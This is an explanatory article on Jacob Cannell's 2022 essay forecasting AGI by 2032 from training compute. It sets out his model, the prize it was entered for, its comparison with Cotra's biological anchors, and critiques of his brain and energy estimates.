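# Jacob Cannell's "AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power: Less Long, More Short"

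## The post, the prize and the model

"AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power: Less Long, More Short" is an essay by Jacob Cannell about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any work a person can, will arrive. Cannell posted it on 6 October 2022 on two discussion forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, as an entry for a prize. He argues that the capability of a brain or an artificial neural network depends mostly on how much computation goes into training it. The largest AI projects were then approaching the amount he estimated a human brain uses while it matures. He concluded from this that AGI had a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

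An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns the strength of each connection from data. These strengths are its parameters, and their nearest counterpart in a brain is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. In the shorthand used for these totals, 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3e23 FLOP to train.

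### Where the idea comes from

Cannell is the founder and chief executive of Vast.ai, a company that rents out computing hardware. His picture of the brain goes back to his June 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. The company marked the essay's tenth anniversary with a short note, *A Decade Later* (2025). In the 2015 essay, Cannell favours the view that genes supply a learning mechanism, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple inborn circuits, and that the brain learns the rest from experience. He contrasts this with the view that the mind is a collection of specialised circuits laid down by the genes. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted the nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the features of visual cortex, and the animals could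 see with it, though less well than normal ferrets.

If the brain is a general learner, the obvious difference between it and a machine that also learns is size. Cannell wrote in 2015 that AGI could arrive around the time engineers could train networks with about as much computing power as a brain, which he measured very roughly in neurons and synapses. At the time, a single graphics processor could handle around 10 billion connections, while a human brain has some 100 trillion. The 2022 post keeps this reasoning but also counts how long the network trains.

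### The prize

The prize came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it published its odds on several questions about AI and offered money to anyone who could change them. It put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 at 20%. An argument that raised this figure to 45% or lowered it to 10% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it above 75% or below 3% would earn $1.5 million. Cannell put the chance at 75% by 2032. Anyone who accepted that forecast would have to put the chance above 75% for 2043, eleven years later, so he was in effect aiming for the $1.5 million prize.

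Nick Beckstead wrote the announcement, and the odds were his own. He was extremely unsure how much computation AGI would need, so he spread his probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the amount a brain uses and a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used. Recent progress had impressed him enough that he didn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no positive argument for so early a date had changed his view much. Cannell argues that most of the probability belongs at the bottom of Beckstead's range of computation.

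For the prize, AGI means that for any job a human can do, some computer program, not necessarily the same one each time, can do it for $25 an hour or less. AI systems that transform the world as profoundly as this would also count, even if people kept a few jobs, such as emotional support. The definition therefore includes a price, while Cannell's model is about ability. Elsewhere in the post he gives a rough running cost of one graphics processor per AGI worker, at somewhat more than $10,000 a year. For a machine that runs day and night, this is a little over a dollar an hour, so by his estimate the cost would be well below the prize's limit.

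FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed. Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the team, added a note, in a personal capacity, saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Cumulative optimization power

Cannell's name for training compute is cumulative optimization power, or P, and he calculates it as

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in one cycle and T is the number of cycles. For an artificial network the cycles are the steps of its training run. For an animal they are the ticks of its nervous system from birth to maturity. In a plain network C is about equal to the number of connections, since each connection performs roughly one operation per cycle. The honey bee is an easy case. Cannell gives it 1e9 synapses that can each act 100 times a second, and about 1e6 seconds (ten days or so) to mature. That makes 1e8 cycles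 of 1e9 operations, and P is 1e17.

He then says that the intelligence of the best systems is proportional to P. Literal proportionality would require a unit of intelligence, which he doesn't have. He describes a ranking instead. A committee of experts ranking a long list of brains and networks by intelligence would argue about dolphins and crows, but nobody would place a roundworm above a human. Cannell claims that P predicts this order better than any other equally simple quantity he knows of, and he supports this with a table of animals and AI systems.

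The formula requires a network's capacity (N), the number of bits its connections can store, to roughly match the number of bits in its training data (D). Without this condition, a roundworm with about 1e4 synapses firing 100 times a second would reach a P of 1e25, the same as a human, after 300 billion years, even though it would still have only a worm's abilities. Cannell's reason for the condition is that a general learner should, in the worst case, have room to store everything it sees and interpolate between the examples. His figures for humans come close to meeting it, with about 1e15 bits of capacity and 1e16 bits of sensory data by the age of 30. For artificial networks, he adjusts for the redundancy in image data, which the retina strips out before the signal reaches the brain, and for the fact that many networks reuse one stored parameter in many places.

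Even with N and D in balance, P is only a limit. A system cannot be very capable without a lot of training compute, but it can use that much compute and learn nothing. Cannell gives the example of the computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency, which performed the equivalent of about 5e28 operations over several years, thousands of times his figure for a human, with a capacity and a data set of zero. He argues that P is still predictive because competition removes wasteful systems. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection removes brains that waste it. AI companies pay for their hardware, so the market removes wasteful networks in a similar way. The systems that survive either kind of pressure should be close to the limit.

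This makes the model easier to refute in one direction than the other. A system that did far more than its P allows would be strong evidence against it, but if a network has a large P and performs badly, Cannell can attribute that to a poor design or a narrow training task.

### From compute to a date

Cannell estimates the human brain's computation from about 2e14 synapses, each active about once a second on average, which gives roughly 1e14 operations a second. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, but ordinary AI hardware does the multiplication for every connection, active or not. He therefore treats the brain's 1e14 sparse operations as equivalent to perhaps 1e16 operations on a computer. Over 1e9 seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to 1e25 operations.

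He gives this figure an uncertainty of about one order of magnitude, which seems narrow. The conversion from sparse to ordinary operations alone raises the human total by two orders of magnitude. Without it, the total would be 1e23, which GPT-3 had already passed in 2020.

The forecast also depends on the growth of training runs. Cannell took a published data set of AI systems and their training compute, extended its two main trends (one for the very largest projects, one for the rest) and adjusted them for the approaching end of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. On this projection, AI about as capable as a human arrives between 2026 and 2032.

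In Cannell's model, each large project has a chance of producing AGI that depends on its compute. He does not expect AGI to appear the moment a project reaches 1e25. The chance is close to zero well below the human level, climbs along an S-curve as compute passes through the human range, and levels off several orders of magnitude above it, where compute is unlikely to be the limiting factor. Most of the probability therefore falls between the year the first projects enter the range and the year most large projects are past it.

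Cannell gives no formula for this step, but a toy calculation shows how it could work. If each project in the range had an independent 10% chance of producing AGI, thirteen projects would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. The independence assumption is weak because AI companies copy each other's designs, and if all of them lack the same ingredient, the thirteenth attempt adds very little to the first. Cannell's own 75% is a rough, subjective estimate of what a more detailed version of the model would give, with some allowance for things that might break the trend.

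The lottery reading also affects what would count as evidence against Cannell's view. In the comments under the post, he wrote that he expected many models to exceed the brain's training compute without being AGI, because general intelligence also needs a sufficiently general architecture, training environment and objective. A single failure at 1e25 would therefore be weak evidence against his view, but a long run of failures by general-purpose systems far above that level would be much stronger evidence.

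### Why evolution is left out

P covers one lifetime of learning and leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that preceded the human brain. A reader might well object to this omission, since a newborn brain is hardly a blank network.

His first reason is that the genome can specify how to build a brain that learns, but is too small to hold much of what an adult knows. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6e9 bits. That is less than the 1e10 bits he assigns to a honey bee's brain, and less than 1/100,000 of the 1e15 bits he assigns to a human brain.

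Evolution is also slow because it changes a design only once per generation, whereas a brain adjusts itself continuously. By age 30, a human brain has gone through about 1e11 cycles, which Cannell estimates is of the same order as the number of generations back to our single-celled ancestors.

The third reason is that lifespans already reflect the trade-off between the two kinds of learning. Short lives mean quick generations, so evolution can contribute more, while a large brain is only worth having if the animal lives long enough to train it. Cannell made a similar argument when a commenter on the 2015 essay objected that many animals show complex behaviour at birth. He replied that small-brained, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning and rely more on inborn circuits. He concedes in the 2022 post that in the smallest brains evolution's contribution far exceeds anything learned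 in life, so P should be least informative for the animals at the bottom of his table.

But a method that takes little information to describe can still take a very long search to find. Evolution can be left out of the sum only if engineers have already found learning methods about as good as the ones in the genome, or can find them without much effort. Cannell relies on the second possibility. In the comments under the 2022 post, he grants that a software gap remains between artificial networks and the learning methods of brains in general, and that it partly explains why AGI had not yet arrived. But he thinks the gap is closing, and that new ideas are cheap compared with the hardware needed to test them.

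### Cotra's biological anchors

When Cannell wrote, the best-known forecast of this kind was by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI with 2020 methods, and used several biological quantities as possible answers. Her main estimates start from the brain's computing speed. She assumes a model that runs at about 1e16 FLOP per second, estimates how many parameters it would have, and uses measured trends in machine learning to work out how many training examples it would need. She then multiplies by the "horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether the system did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company.

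| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human lifetime | 1e27, raised to 1e28 after she discounts very low values |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, feedback after about half a minute | 1e31 |
| Genome | Brain speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed, feedback after about nine hours | 3e34 |
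| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed, feedback after about a year | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 |

In the comments, Cannell quotes her main estimates as 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36. He took these from a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, probably *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. Her own medians are somewhat higher, though she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were still in flux.

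Cannell's P is closest to her lifetime anchor, to which she gave very little weight. The 2021 essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, which argues against her on this, reports that she did so partly because such a low figure did not seem to fit the size and training needs of existing neural networks. Cannell relies entirely on this kind of figure, and he dismisses the horizon length as an arbitrary constant that makes the requirement much bigger.

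Cotra's short-horizon estimate is a million times Cannell's 1e25, and her long-horizon estimate is ten trillion times his. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest training runs have grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Even if fourfold annual growth could continue, closing the first gap would take ten years and closing the second more than twenty, ignoring any improvement in methods. Cotra's 2020 report had a median date of around 2050, and by the time Cannell posted she had moved her own to 2040, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts.

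Sarma and colleagues also object that forecasters who work this way assume, but have not shown, that brain-sized compute leads to AGI. That applies to Cannell at least as much as to Cotra, since he has only one anchor. He responds that the same measure already works for bees, ravens and the AI systems of the past decade.

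## Comparing brains and neural networks by training compute

Cannell's evidence for this is a table that ranks 17 brains, parts of brains and neural networks by training compute. About half of the table appears below. AlexNet was the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. VPT (Video PreTraining) is an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft, mostly by imitating recordings of human players. The capacity and data figures for these two include Cannell's adjustments for shared parameters and redundant images.

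| System | Training compute, P (operations) | Capacity, N (bits) | Data, D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1e11 | 1e5 | 1e8 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 | 1e10 | 1e12 |
| AlexNet | 5e17 | 1e10 | 2e10 |
| Cat | 2e21 | 1e13 | 1e13 |
| Raven | 2e22 | 2e13 | 1e14 |
| VPT | 5e22 | 3e12 | 2e12 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 3e12 | 5e12 |
| Human | 1e25 | 1e15 | 1e16 |
| Ethereum mining (compute without learning) | 5e28 | 0 | 0 |

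For the cat, Cannell starts from 1.2 billion neurons and assumes a thousand synapses for each, which makes 1.2e12 synapses. Each can act up to 100 times a second, and a cat takes about 2e7 seconds, or just under eight months, to mature:

1.2e12 × 100 × 2e7 ≈ 2e21

A human has about 2e14 synapses and, by his reckoning, trains for 1e9 seconds:

2e14 × 100 × 1e9 = 2e25

Cannell rounds this to 1e25. The raven has about twice as many neurons as the cat and takes five times as long to grow up, so its greater training compute comes mostly from its slower development.

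The factor of 100 is a maximum rate, and without it the human total drops below GPT-3's. Dividing the other animals' totals by 100 as well would lower the cat to 2e19 and the raven to 2e20, both below DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo at 5e20. The animals would keep their order but rank lower relative to the networks, and the forecast depends on that comparison.

### How much the ranking tests

Cannell writes that he picked the systems semi-randomly, by their importance and before doing any calculations, and that adding hundreds more would give much the same result. But he never ran the test he describes. The expert committee that ranks the systems is imaginary, and he computes no correlation between its ranking and P.

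The six whole animals in the table are also too far apart to show whether P is a better measure than brain size. P rises by 14 orders of magnitude from the roundworm to the human, and ranking the animals by the storage capacity of their synapses gives the same order. Comparing GPT-3 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, is more useful. Chinchilla has fewer than half as many parameters but was trained on more text, with twice the compute, and it performs better. That favours P over size, although ranking the two models by amount of training data alone would give the same result.

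Comparing animals with networks is harder because most of the networks specialize in separate fields, which Cannell concedes makes direct comparison mostly meaningless. He still suggests that most people would rank DQN, DeepMind's 2013 Atari player, near the honey bee or perhaps the lizard, and VPT near the cat. By his figures, DQN had a twenty-fifth of the bee's compute and VPT had 25 times the cat's. Errors of that size hardly matter on a scale of 14 orders of magnitude, but they matter more at the human end, where he allows for only about one.

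### Whether capacity matches data

In the comments, Cannell called the match between capacity (N) and data (D) "shockingly good". The two are close for the cat and for GPT-3, which had less than twice as many bits of data as of capacity. Data exceeds capacity by a factor of ten for the human, a hundred for the honey bee and a thousand for the roundworm. An early classifier of handwritten digits had 80 times more capacity than data, but Cannell counts this as support for his view because engineers can easily prune such networks.

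The adjustments leave a lot of room for judgment. VPT stores about 1e10 bits and was trained on about 2e15 bits of raw video, a factor of 200,000 apart before any adjustment. For the human language cortex, Cannell gives a range for D from 6e10 bits, if only words count, to 1e15, if signals from the rest of the brain count too. The cortex's capacity of 1e14 bits falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that a mismatch in this row was very unlikely.

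Language models are a cleaner test because text needs no such correction. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) studied eight models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-3, Cannell counts 16 bits per parameter and 10 bits per token. By the same conversions, the largest of the eight Pythia models had 27 times as much data as capacity, and the smallest had 13,000 times as much.

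Meta's Llama 3, released with open weights in 2024, is a stronger counterexample than Pythia, which was built for research and so might be excused from a rule about efficient systems. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives it over a thousand times more data than capacity. Developers train small models this heavily because small models are cheaper to run. Cannell's argument from competition covers only the cost of training, but the market also rewards low running costs. The condition still excludes his 300-billion-year-old roundworm, whose data would exceed its capacity by 17 orders of magnitude, but it holds much more loosely among successful systems than he thought.

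### VPT, cats and Minecraft

The first version of the post claimed that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, replied that this seemed "wildly false". Shah, an organiser of the BASALT competition for Minecraft agents, asked whether Cannell expected anyone to win its Blue Sky award that year. Entrants could start from VPT, so if it played like an expert, they would only have to bring out skills it already had.

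Cannell read the rules and withdrew the claim. He noted that it also contradicted his own model, since VPT had far less training compute than a human. In the revised post, he credits VPT with crafting diamond tools, one of the game's harder goals. He put the chance of someone winning the award that year at 20%, or 60% if entrants had an extra year and as much compute as OpenAI had used for VPT. Shah found both figures reasonable.

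According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, the Blue Sky award offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of four tasks. The tasks were finding a cave, making a waterfall and framing a scenic view of it, penning animals, and building a house in the style of a village. Human-level meant that judges preferred the agent's recordings to a person's at least half the time. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of 63 teams averaged 0.73 on a scale where two expert humans scored 2.17 and 2.43, and that it fell short of both humans on every task. That team had also written scripts by hand for parts of the work, such as putting up walls. The organisers' list of prizes paid doesn't include the Blue Sky award.

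The prize went unclaimed, as a 20% estimate would lead one to expect. The result is also little evidence about large amounts of compute, because the organisers limited finalists to four days of training on one old graphics processor. But it does confirm Shah's point that VPT was a long way from expert play. Milani and colleagues note that even the VPT model best suited to obtaining diamonds succeeded in only 20% of attempts.

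Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. Cannell imagined training VPT on head-camera footage of cats and then having it play a game that simulates a cat's life. He thought VPT could learn to do well, whereas a cat wired into Minecraft would never get diamonds. Shah answered that simulations are much less varied than the real world, and that VPT might only have memorised the most common human strategies. Cannell replied that many house cats see little beyond one house, and that a cat's brainstem supplies ready-made movements that its cortex only has to trigger. Shah accepted that this would make VPT's ranking more plausible, since some of a cat's ability would then come from inborn systems that P leaves out.

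Cannell guesses that VPT's method could reach cat-level behaviour in such a game with perhaps ten times more compute. VPT had already used 25 times as much compute as a cat, so the total would be 250 times the cat's. If networks needed the same multiple to match a human, they would require 2.5e27 FLOP instead of 1e25. At the fourfold annual growth that Sarma and colleagues estimate, this would add about four years to the forecast. His guess was offhand, but it is consistent with his admission that brains still have better learning methods.

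### PaLM and Gato

Another commenter said that two systems from 2022 seemed less capable than the comparison implied. PaLM, a Google language model, seemed far below human level to them, though its training took 2.6e24 FLOP, a quarter of the human figure. Gato, a DeepMind network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, seemed less capable than a lizard. Cannell answered that PaLM should be compared with the human language cortex, which he puts at 1e24 FLOP, and that the two were perhaps about level. He flatly disagreed about Gato, placing it closer to a raven, though he hadn't looked up its training compute.

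The lizard and the raven differ by a factor of 2,000 in Cannell's table. If two informed people can disagree that much about one system, a real committee would probably struggle to merge the animals and the networks into a single list.

Cannell also argued that individual cases like these don't count much against the model, because it predicts only a correlation. He thought that even a weak correlation would strongly support so simple a model, given how many brains and networks one could add to the list, and he asked whether anyone knew of a simple rival that did better. This is a fair defence of compute as a predictor, but no single system can refute a correlation, and Cannell hadn't measured the one he was defending.

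The reply also weakens the forecast. Predicting a date with the model requires knowing roughly where human-level ability lies on the scale, and a weak correlation is compatible with AGI at 1e24 or at 1e28. If compute grows fourfold a year, an error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by five years, almost as long as Cannell's window from 2026 to 2032.

### Whether biological anchors fit the past as well

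Cannell prefers P to Cotra's biological anchors because, he argues, it is better at postdiction, which means accounting for outcomes already known when the model was made. A commenter replied that the two did about equally well. Cannell answered that Cotra's method, applied to the systems in his table, would have put AI far below primate-level vision in 2022. The commenter thought vision was a good example, since machines plainly see well, but didn't accept that any AI matched a raven, and asked to see the calculation. Cannell added evidence about vision to the post but never supplied the calculation.

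A rough comparison is possible with CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI image model trained with about 1e21 FLOP. Cannell ranks it between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a human, and he takes the monkey's visual cortex to be a thousandth the size of a human brain. By Cotra's method, a system a thousand times smaller needs a thousandth as many parameters. If it needs one training example per parameter, as the commenter assumed for simplicity, it also needs a thousandth as many examples, so the compute falls by a factor of a million. Her short-horizon estimate then drops from 1e31 to 1e25 FLOP, which is still ten thousand times CLIP's training compute.

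This comparison favours Cannell partly because the estimate from Cotra's method assumes feedback after about half a minute, whereas an image classifier gets feedback on every image. With a horizon of one second, the estimate falls to about 3e23. Cannell estimates that classification uses only about a tenth of the neurons in the visual system, which lowers the requirement another hundredfold, to 3e21. Cotra's method then overshoots CLIP by a factor of three, while Cannell's P for the same tenth of the monkey's visual cortex is 1e20, which undershoots it by a factor of ten. On these assumptions the commenter was right, and vision doesn't favour either method.

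The horizon length accounts for much of the difference here, and Cannell thinks the concept is badly formed. If it mattered, he argued, researchers who measure how networks improve with scale would already have found it. The nearest real problem he could think of was the scarcity of rewards in trial-and-error learning, which he thought brains and advanced networks avoid by constantly predicting their own input. The commenter also doubted the concept, but wanted an argument against it, not an appeal to its absence from the literature. Past systems can't settle the matter, because most of those in the table got their feedback within seconds, while Cotra's longer horizons are for skills like running a company, which nobody had yet trained a network to learn directly.

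### Language models and the language cortex

At the human end of the scale, Cannell relies most on comparing language models with the parts of the cortex that handle language. He takes these parts to be a tenth of the brain, which puts their training compute at 1e24 operations, compared with 3e23 for GPT-3 and 6e23 for Chinchilla. This is reasonable as a comparison of abilities, because the models of 2022 had mastered grammar and much of meaning, and what they lacked, such as long-term memory and general reasoning, depends on other brain regions in people. Cannell also makes the stronger claim, based on brain imaging, that the networks and the cortex compute the same things in the same ways.

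In these experiments, researchers give a person and a model the same text and record the person's brain activity. They fit a regression that predicts the activity from the model's internal state, then test it on text they held back. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way on three sets of recordings. After allowing for noise, GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted 100% of the variation in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better.

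Much of this result has not held up. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Schrimpf's team had divided the data at random, so sentences from one passage could be in both the fitting set and the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are easy to predict from each other. With this split, a baseline that used only closeness in time, and no information about language, beat GPT2-XL on the main data set. When Feghhi's team held back whole passages instead, sentence length, sentence position and word meanings without context together accounted for 81% to 90% of what GPT2-XL could predict.

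Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Among models that take context into account, they no longer found a reliable link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity. They limit this conclusion to Schrimpf's three data sets and note that studies using longer, more natural stories often do find the link.

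Schrimpf is also a senior author of the Pythia study, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues held back whole stories or topics for testing. They found that the models' similarity to the brain's language network peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training and then levelled off, while the models' knowledge and reasoning kept improving. The peak is close to the 6 billion tokens that Cannell estimates a person takes in by age 30, which fits his view that similar data produce similar circuits.

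The training compute fits Cannell's view less well. The largest model in the study reached its peak similarity to the brain after about 3e20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 3,000 times less than he assigns to the language cortex. Further training made the models more capable but not more brain-like, so similarity to the brain is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to match one.

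Tests on other recordings have given mixed results. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required models to beat strict controls, such as random features and features shifted in time, and to reproduce patterns that recur between brain recordings. None of 146 comparisons passed. Brain recordings passed a similar check against each other in one data set but not in a second, so the method can detect a real resemblance at least some of the time. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applied a looser standard to the same three sets of recordings, and 67 of 432 results met it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that, for people following *The Little Prince*, context-sensitive models added some information to fixed word meanings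 but had no broad advantage across the whole brain.

There is also evidence for a real connection. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to lose their resemblance to brain activity while keeping their ability to model text did worse on linguistic tests than comparable models that kept the resemblance. The correlations in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* persisted when the number of variables was reduced, and they appeared only for models trained on human language. Some shared structure therefore seems likely, though far less than a score of 100% suggested. Cannell's ranking could be right even without shared structure, because a network might do the language cortex's job in a different way. His claim that the two work in the same way needs much more evidence than these results provide.

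He makes the same claim about vision, where networks had predicted activity in the visual cortex since about 2016. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests this using the relationships between visual regions, which vary little from person to person. Even the models that rank highest on the usual scores often fail to reproduce these relationships.

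## Whether matching the brain's compute is enough

Cannell's forecast could come true even if neural networks and brains work differently, as long as human intelligence comes from a large amount of computation and not from something peculiar to the human brain. But he has to explain why only humans have advanced technology.

Cannell's explanation starts with the size of the human brain, which is about four times larger than he would expect in a primate of our size, and with the long childhood and schooling that give it more time to train. He argues that early humans at some point became able to pass on techniques reliably enough for culture to accumulate. A richer culture made bigger brains and longer childhoods more worthwhile, and these enriched the culture further. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction.

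Language also added a compressed record of other people's lives to the data a human brain trains on, whereas an animal learns only from its own life. Cannell estimates one person's sensory input at 1e16 bits and humanity's combined experience at 1e27 bits, the total for 100 billion lives.

The rival explanation is that evolution found a new brain architecture on the way to humans. Cannell rejects it for three reasons. First, he thinks neuroscientists would have found any major new mechanism by 2022, and they have found little sign of one. Second, evolution had too few generations and genetic changes to do much more than adjust the settings of the existing primate design. Third, the neocortex, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia do similar jobs in other mammals, and most vertebrates share the same general brain plan. He cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the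 human brain is essentially a scaled-up primate brain.

The last two reasons make an entirely new mechanism unlikely, but they don't rule out a small change with large effects. Cannell adds evidence from the history of AI. People have thought that planning, then pattern recognition, then language was what made humans special, and machines made great progress on each, largely through more computing power. He asks what is left that could break the trend. Long-term memory and general reasoning were still possible answers in 2022, since by his own account language models lacked them.

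### Elephants and pilot whales

Some long-lived animals have brains as large as ours. If intelligence depends mainly on computation, these animals should be nearly as intelligent as people.

An elephant has about 2.6e11 neurons, three times as many as a human. (The post says 2.6e9, which is a slip.) Cannell replies that most of these are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each. In the cerebral cortex, which holds most of a mammal's synapses, an elephant has 5.6e9 neurons and a human about 1.5e10. He adds that elephants are among the most intelligent animals. They use tools, recognise themselves in mirrors and may bury their dead.

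The correction for the cerebellum is reasonable, but Cannell doesn't apply it consistently. If he estimated the elephant's synapses as he does the cat's, at a thousand for every neuron in the brain, he would get 2.6e14, more than the 2e14 he gives a human. Even after the correction, the elephant's cortex has more than a third as many neurons as ours, and that gap is within the error of Cannell's estimates, which are accurate only to about a factor of ten.

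The long-finned pilot whale is a harder case, with 3.7e10 neurons in its cortex, about two and a half times the human number. Cannell points out that it reaches sexual maturity about 50% faster, so its brain has less time to train. This is a fair reply, since training time is part of his formula, but the shorter training doesn't fully offset the extra neurons. If the whale has as many synapses per neuron as we do and trains for between half and two-thirds as long, its P would still be 1.2 to 1.6 times ours.

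He therefore adds two explanations from outside the formula. The open ocean offers less to learn and few chances to use tools. And a brain uses a relatively small share of a huge animal's energy, so it is under less selection pressure to be efficient. Both are plausible, but he seems to have added them to account for the whales. Elsewhere in his table, he measures an animal's data by how many bits its senses deliver, without considering how much there is to learn from them.

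The culture hypothesis gives Cannell a better defence. A whale could have as much computation as a person and still have no technology, because it has no hands and no way of accumulating techniques. P would then be a poor guide to what an animal achieves. This matters less for AI, since language models train directly on the written record of human culture and don't have to build their own.

### The energy limit on the brain

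Cannell's figure of 1e25 assumes that a synapse does about one simple operation each time it receives a signal. If a synapse does far more, the figure is far too low. He tries to rule this out with physics in an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*.

Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. Cannell argues that a computer needs more like 1 eV per bit to work quickly and reliably. He likens the work of a synapse to multiplying two numbers at 8-bit precision, using quantities of charge instead of digits. He estimates that this takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each, or 10,000 eV. The brain runs on about 10 watts, enough for roughly 6e15 such multiplications a second if it used all its power for them. That is only 60 times his estimate of the brain's actual rate, 1e14 a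 second. The brain's wiring needs perhaps another watt, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit and has little room for hidden computation.

Cannell also concludes that Moore's law should end at about the time machines match the brain, because computer chips are approaching the same limits. A commenter on the 2022 post doubted that this would persuade many people, since those who expect AGI later mostly believe that the brain has better algorithms, not more efficient hardware.

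### The contest to check the physics

In 2023 Cannell used the essay to dispute a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel admired the essay but couldn't judge the physics, so he announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He offered to reward entries that advanced the debate, whether or not they were right, and Cannell matched the money. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel named four winners of $150 each: Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and two commenters who write as DaemonicSigil and spxtr.

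Byrnes disputes Cannell's claim about wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each using about 1 eV to copy the bit to the next. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes replies that a short wire on a chip is at the same voltage throughout, so it holds one bit and copies nothing. Chips lose a lot of energy in their wires because engineers run them at the voltage that transistors need, about 500 millivolts, when less than 1 millivolt would be enough to carry the signal. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so in principle it could fall about a millionfold. Byrnes doesn't expect this soon, because nobody has found a practical way to manufacture such chips.

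Erdil had suggested testing Cannell's limit on a real cable, and spxtr worked out an example. A 100-metre commercial coaxial cable can lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's minimum of 10 femtojoules. Cannell later conceded that his first account of such cables was wrong, but he maintains that his limit holds for wires much thinner than the signal's wavelength, like those in chips and brains.

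DaemonicSigil disputed how much energy it takes to erase a bit. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he points out that a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use less than 0.32 eV, far below Cannell's figure for a synapse. His later entry, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, describes a slow procedure that reliably erases a bit using close to the Landauer minimum. Mike Frank, whose work Cannell had cited for the 1 eV figure, joined the discussion and said that he had been describing conventional designs, which discard the signal's energy. Other methods can in theory use less, but they take longer, and their control machinery may also use a lot of energy. Cannell agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation".

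Gietelink Oldenziel was much more sceptical after the contest. He thought the segment model of wires was probably invalid, but still found Cannell's discussion of the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible.

The winning entries weaken the AGI forecast less than they weaken the essay. Cannell gets 1e14 operations a second by counting synapses and signals, and none of the entries shows that the count is wrong. But he loses his proof that the brain couldn't be doing much more. Yudkowsky objected in the contest thread that the brain wastes energy, because one signal across a synapse releases thousands of molecules, and lets in thousands of charged particles, that the cell must then pump back. If he is right, the brain has even less energy left for computation that the count misses, which supports a low estimate of what it computes.

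Byrnes thought the dispute had little bearing on AI. He wrote that even if a machine as capable as a person used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage.

### A much higher estimate of the brain's computation

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the human brain's compute at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second. They wrote the paper for a later Open Philanthropy contest and gave AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance. At 1e14 synaptic events per second, their estimate comes to one to ten million FLOP per event. Over the 1e9 seconds of Cannell's human lifetime, the brain would perform 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times his 1e25. At fourfold annual growth, training runs would need another seven or eight years to reach that range.

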